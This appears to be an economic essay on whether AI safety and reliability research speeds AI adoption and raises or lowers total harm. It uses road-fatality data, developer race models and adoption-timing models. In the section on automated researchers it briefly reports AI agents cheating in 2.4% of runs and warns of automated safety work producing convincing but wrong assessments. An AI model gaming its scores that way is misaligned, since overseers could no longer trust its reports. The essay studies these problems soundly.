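Research may reduce some harms and leave others untouched. Suppose everyday failures cost 100 in total and severe failures cost 20, and that use grows by 80% after an improvement:

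| | Before | Research halves everyday harm per use | Research halves both kinds per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday failures | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Severe failures | 20 | 36 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 126 | 108 |

When the research halves only everyday harm, the average harm per use falls by 42%, so total harm rises if use grows by more than 71%. This case is plausible because users respond mainly to the failures they see and suffer from themselves. They use AI more when everyday failures become rarer, and the additional use exposes other people to severe failures more often.

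Whether the total rises or falls depends on the starting number for severe failures, which is the least certain number because such failures are so rare that nobody has good figures for them. If it had been 5, the total would have fallen from 105 to 99. If it had been 100, the total would have risen from 200 to 270.

Severe harm may not grow in proportion to use, either. If another million people asked a chatbot for recipes, the danger of a cyberattack would barely rise, because it depends more on whether a few attackers have access. But if most banks come to depend on the same model, one fault could disrupt all of them at once, and severe harm would grow faster than use.

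### The benefits of extra use

A rise in total harm can be worth accepting if the added benefits are larger. If the figures above are the harm from one unit of use, and users bear the everyday harm while others bear the severe harm, people will at first use AI only where it is worth more than 100 to them. After research halves everyday harm, they will also adopt uses worth between 50 and 100. If these new uses are worth 75 on average, 80% growth in use adds 60 in benefits and 6 in total harm, a net gain to society of 54.

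Not every new use is worthwhile. Each one now does 70 of harm, so a use worth 60 benefits its user by 10 but harms everyone else by 20. If severe harm were 100 per unit instead of 20, total harm would rise by 70, more than the 60 in new benefits. Catalini and colleagues propose making adopters liable for the severe harm, which would keep out uses that do more harm than good.

Extra use can also reduce harm directly, by replacing something more dangerous. Waymo's figures for serious crashes suggest that a driverless mile does 15% of the harm of a human-driven one. If so, more driverless miles make the roads safer as long as over 15% of them replace human driving and the rest are new trips. The calculation is less favourable if passengers would otherwise have taken a train. Similarly, a chatbot that gives imperfect medical advice does less harm if it replaces a worse website than if it replaces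 a visit to a doctor.

### What happened on the roads

Cars became much safer per mile while Americans drove far more, so they provide a long record of both effects. The figures below come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table published by the US Federal Highway Administration:

| Period | Change in deaths per mile | Growth in miles that would cancel it | Actual growth in miles | Deaths in first and last year |
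|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–1972 | −79% | 376% | 1,382% | 17,870 and 55,600 |
| 1972–2024 | −73% | 270% | 161% | 55,600 and 39,254 |

Deaths per mile fell by similar proportions in both periods, but total deaths tripled in the first and fell by 29% in the second. By 1972 most Americans who wanted to drive already could, so the number of miles driven grew more slowly. If AI follows the same pattern, safety improvements will reduce total harm most clearly after adoption begins to level off. Road deaths are still falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety agency, puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, a fall of 6.7%, while miles driven rose by 0.9%.

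Rising incomes, cheaper cars and new roads probably explain most of the growth in driving before 1972, so these figures do not show that safer cars caused people to drive more. If Americans had driven as far in 1972 at the 1923 death rate per mile, about 265,000 would have died that year. By this comparison, safety improvements prevented many deaths, even though total deaths rose.

Deaths per mile also depend on roads, medical care and drivers' behaviour, as well as on the car. Between 2019 and 2020, miles driven fell by 11% because of the pandemic, but deaths rose by 7%, although the cars were almost the same.

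The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that riskier driving had cancelled the benefit of the safety features, such as seat belts, that US law began to require in the 1960s. He said that drivers who felt protected took more risks, so fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did. Deaths per mile fell by 20% between 1966 and 1972, but they had already been falling for decades, so national figures cannot show whether Peltzman was right.

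Later research has generally found a weaker response. In a 2003 study of US seat belt laws, for example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that drivers became more careless.

Evidence from roads therefore gives little support to the idea that people cancel out safety improvements. AI users may respond more strongly than drivers do in some settings. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a model's explanations seemed to replace people's own checking, whereas a seat belt does none of the driver's work.

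### Competition between developers

Developers of AI compete with one another, which gives them a reason to take risks that most drivers lack. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI systems. Their model concerns how much danger developers accept when they build a system, while the harm condition concerns how much people use it. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, describes the reasoning, which runs as follows:

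1. Each developer chooses a combination of safety and performance. Given what researchers know, it can get more performance only by accepting more risk.
2. Higher performance helps it beat its rivals, but a disaster would hurt it too, so it stops at some level of risk.
3. A safety breakthrough becomes available to everyone. At the old level of performance, every system would now be safer.
4. Additional performance now costs less safety than before, so each developer aims higher. Its rivals do the same, so they may all give up the added safety without any of them pulling ahead.
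5. Once performance reaches a level that would be prohibitively expensive to exceed, developers can no longer exchange safety for performance. Any further safety advance then reduces risk.

An invented example shows how a small advance can disappear. Suppose two developers compete, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same kind of contest in a related model. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the chance that it does equals its performance multiplied by a danger factor. A disaster costs each developer as much as winning is worth, and performance cannot exceed 25. If each developer makes its best choice given what the other does, the results are:

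| Danger factor | Performance each developer chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 20% |
| 1% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.8% | 25 | 20% |
| 0.4% | 25 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 25 | 5% |

Halving the danger factor from 2% to 1% does not reduce risk. A developer that raises its performance by 1% improves its chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, whether its performance starts at 10 or 20. That gain is worth the extra danger until the risk reaches 20%, so both developers raise performance until the risk is the same as before. Cutting the factor from 2% to 0.4% does reduce risk, because performance reaches its limit before the risk returns to 20%. Halving the factor still has some value, since the public gets a more capable system for the same danger.

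In some versions of the model, a safety advance raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation says this happens only if the advance works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. It calls both assumptions quite restrictive and considers the result highly unlikely in practice. The model therefore gives much stronger reason to expect a small advance to achieve little than to expect it to do harm.

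Surprisingly, the model also implies that an advance in safety research makes a reckless developer's system safer, because that developer is already at the performance limit. A fairly cautious developer has room to become bolder and may use the advance to do so. However, Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model ignores research that raises the limit itself. Frontier models now improve every few months, so developers may rarely stay at a limit for long.

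Some safety work doesn't involve this tradeoff. Jensen and colleagues' model includes a parameter for how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. They note that it can be zero or negative where only safe products sell, and give autonomous vehicles as an example. Everyday reliability often fits this description, since customers want it and developers gain nothing by giving it up. The model is more relevant to severe failures, which customers are less likely to notice before they buy.

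*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives.

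If enough firms are racing to build AGI, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose from achieving it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it causes no catastrophe, that it has a 60% chance of causing one whoever builds it, and that every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The winner's expected loss is 20. But a firm that drops out still faces the 60% chance of losing 100 if its rivals continue. Staying in a race of ten equal firms gives it a 10% chance of winning, and with a 40% chance of no catastrophe, that adds 4 to its expected payoff.

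In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both safety and speed. Credible promises to move carefully also help, since rivals respond by slowing down. If outside funders pay for safety research that a firm would otherwise have funded itself, the firm can spend the money it saves on speed, and it probably will in a crowded race.

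Both models are theoretical and concern extreme dangers from the most advanced systems. They are little help in judging whether a better error-checker would make an accounting tool more dangerous.

### How fast to adopt while learning about harm

Total harm also depends on timing, because society can avoid some damage if it discovers a problem before a technology becomes hard to remove. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry decides when to switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. For example, suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it will arrive at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without one, their estimate should fall from 50% to 27%.

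An industry should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the technology would add 20 a year and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, there is a 50% chance of being stuck, which would mean a loss of 3,000. The expected loss is 30, more than the gain of 20, so the industry should wait. If research on rollback and backup systems halves the chance of being stuck, the expected loss drops to 15 and the industry should switch now. Assurance research can therefore justify faster adoption even if it doesn't make a disaster less likely.

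Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best pace of adoption is gradual, with most adoption coming after people are fairly sure the technology is safe. They also find that if the damage from a disaster is large and grows with the technology's power, faster improvement generally calls for slower adoption. Firms left to themselves may adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Research that encourages such firms to adopt sooner could move them further from the best pace, unless it also reduces the potential damage.

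The case for waiting depends on learning about harm without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only through use, and that wider use makes them more likely to come to light. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 30 in each. Society values the second period at 90% of the first. The expected result in the first period is a loss of 0.5, but adopting AI everywhere would reveal whether the damage is real. The best policy then depends on what society can undo or test:

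| Situation | Best policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Society can abandon AI if it proves harmful | Adopt everywhere at once | 5.4 |
| Society cannot reverse adoption | Start with about 46% of possible uses | 0.9 |
| A quick test reveals the harm before anyone adopts | Test, then adopt everywhere if AI is harmless | 12.4 |

The last row, added to Gans's cases, suggests that testing research is most valuable when society cannot reverse adoption. A perfect test is worth 11.5 in that case, compared with 7 if adoption can be reversed. Without such a test, limited early use may be the only way to learn, as with driverless cars, which need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate their reliability. This argument for early use is much weaker when failures are severe, because the first clear sign of danger could be the disaster itself.

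Research on everyday failures might also hide useful warnings. People who see a chatbot invent facts every day have reason not to trust it with anything critical. If developers remove the visible mistakes without fixing the underlying fault, people may take the lack of mistakes as evidence of safety. They would then adopt AI faster because the research had made the evidence less informative.

### What extra funding changes

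Someone deciding whether to fund a project needs to know what would happen without their money. If a firm would have developed the same method a year later, funding it now brings forward its benefits and its effect on adoption by a year. If nobody else would have done the work, the funder is responsible for its whole effect. Christiano made this argument about training on human feedback, which he thought companies would soon have adopted anyway.

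The best survey of what firms fund, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), is now two years old. It categorizes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers concerned large-scale accidents or misuse, so the survey does not cover all assurance research. The largest categories were better use of human feedback (39%), interpretability (24%), robustness (13%) and safety evaluations (11%).

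Delaney and colleagues also considered three reasons for a company to do each kind of work: its reputation, current or expected regulation, and more useful products. Human feedback serves all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive and much more helpful. Robustness lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses, and Delaney and colleagues call it key to further commercialisation. Their reasoning supports the claim that assurance speeds diffusion, but it also implies that companies will fund much of the research that speeds it.

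They identified three kinds of research that companies were unlikely to pursue much further:

- **Safety by design.** Researchers look for ways to build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs about their behaviour. The companies had published two papers on it.
- **Model organisms of misalignment.** Researchers deliberately create simple cases of deception or other worrying behaviour and test whether safety methods work on them. The companies had published one paper.
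- **Multi-agent safety.** Researchers study the dangers that arise when AI systems interact. The companies had published none.

These counts miss unpublished work. This omission matters most for robustness research, because publishing a defence can help attackers. The companies' priorities may also have changed. They now sell systems in which many agents work together, so they have more reason than in 2024 to study multi-agent failures, at least those that frustrate customers.

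Safety evaluations are a special case because developers do want them, but may want easy ones, since failing a test hurts them. Delaney and colleagues note that outside evaluators face a similar temptation if developers choose whom to hire. Independent funding could therefore improve evaluations even where developers already spend heavily on them.

### Cheap research on measurable failures

Automation may now change which research is scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, hallucination, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on several benchmarks and built on one another's results. The agents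 were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven.

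The comparison was unequal because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so its score probably included some luck. But the difference in cost is large. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing power for training. One human researcher, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, costs $1,200 for eight hours.

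If these results carry over to larger models, a grant to reduce a well-measured failure will add less than it used to, because any developer could do the work cheaply. Developers already have a strong reason to reduce hallucination, because their customers complain about it. Better measurements would become more valuable, since automated researchers need a reliable score to optimise. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise.

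Problems without a reliable score are much harder to hand over to AI agents. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated safety research could produce convincing but wrong assessments even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. The agents may also share the same blind spots. Even where a reliable score exists, Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

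Shared blind spots can make a safety assessment far too optimistic. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spots. A developer that wrongly assumes independence would underestimate the chance of missing the fault by a factor of a hundred, and might release a system it would otherwise have held back.

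Automation could therefore lead to the unfavourable case in the earlier calculation, in which everyday failures fall quickly, use grows, and severe failures per use stay the same. The division is not exact, because the ten failures also included power seeking and compliance with harmful requests. But a better score on a power-seeking benchmark is only indirect evidence of how a much more capable system would behave in situations with real stakes.

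### Comparing kinds of research

The likely effects of the main kinds of assurance research differ enough that a single verdict on all of it would be misleading. The table gives a judgement based on the models and cases so far:

| Research on | Effect on diffusion | Effect on risk | Would firms fund it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reliability | Large where users pay for mistakes | Fewer everyday failures per use, but more exposure to severe ones | Mostly |
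| Severe failures | Small, unless somebody is withholding a product | Potentially the largest reduction, though competition may cancel small advances | Only in part |
| Evaluation | Faster for sound systems, slower for unsound ones | Lower if people act on honest results, higher if tests give false comfort | Yes, but they may prefer easy tests |
| Safeguards against misuse | Large for withheld models, negative for users blocked by mistake | Lower for each release, but some releases would not otherwise happen | Often, if they fear blame or regulation |

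Everyday reliability has the strongest link to the spread of AI, but outside funding for it probably changes the least, because customers reward it, firms can measure it, and automated researchers are making it cheaper. A funder worried about speeding up AI would slow it very little by avoiding this work. Supporting it would also do little to reduce risk, except in areas firms neglect, such as tools for public hospitals that cannot pay much.

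Research on severe failures, by contrast, brings in few users directly. It speeds adoption mainly when a developer or government refuses to allow a release without it. In that case, a small advance may do little more than make a slightly too dangerous system barely acceptable. Suppose a developer will release a system only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. Research that cuts the chance from 1.5% to 0.9% leads to a release, so the public's risk from that system rises from zero to 0.9%. Research that cuts it to 0.01% also leads to a release, but adds only a ninetieth as much risk.

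The value of safeguards depends partly on what rivals do. If a competitor would soon release an equally capable model with weak protections, a safeguarded model may draw customers away from it and reduce harm overall. But attackers will still choose the less protected model, so one company's better safeguards protect the public only while that company keeps its lead, unless other developers adopt them too. Publishing the methods would help other developers do so, though it might also help attackers get around the safeguards.

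Evaluation is the only kind of research in the table that can directly give people a reason to stop. Its effect on risk depends on whether someone with authority will act on a bad result. A test that finds a dangerous fault reduces harm if the developer delays the release, but a developer that expects to release anyway has little reason to look for the fault. Funding for independent evaluation is therefore worth more where a regulator, insurer or large customer has agreed in advance which results would stop a deployment.
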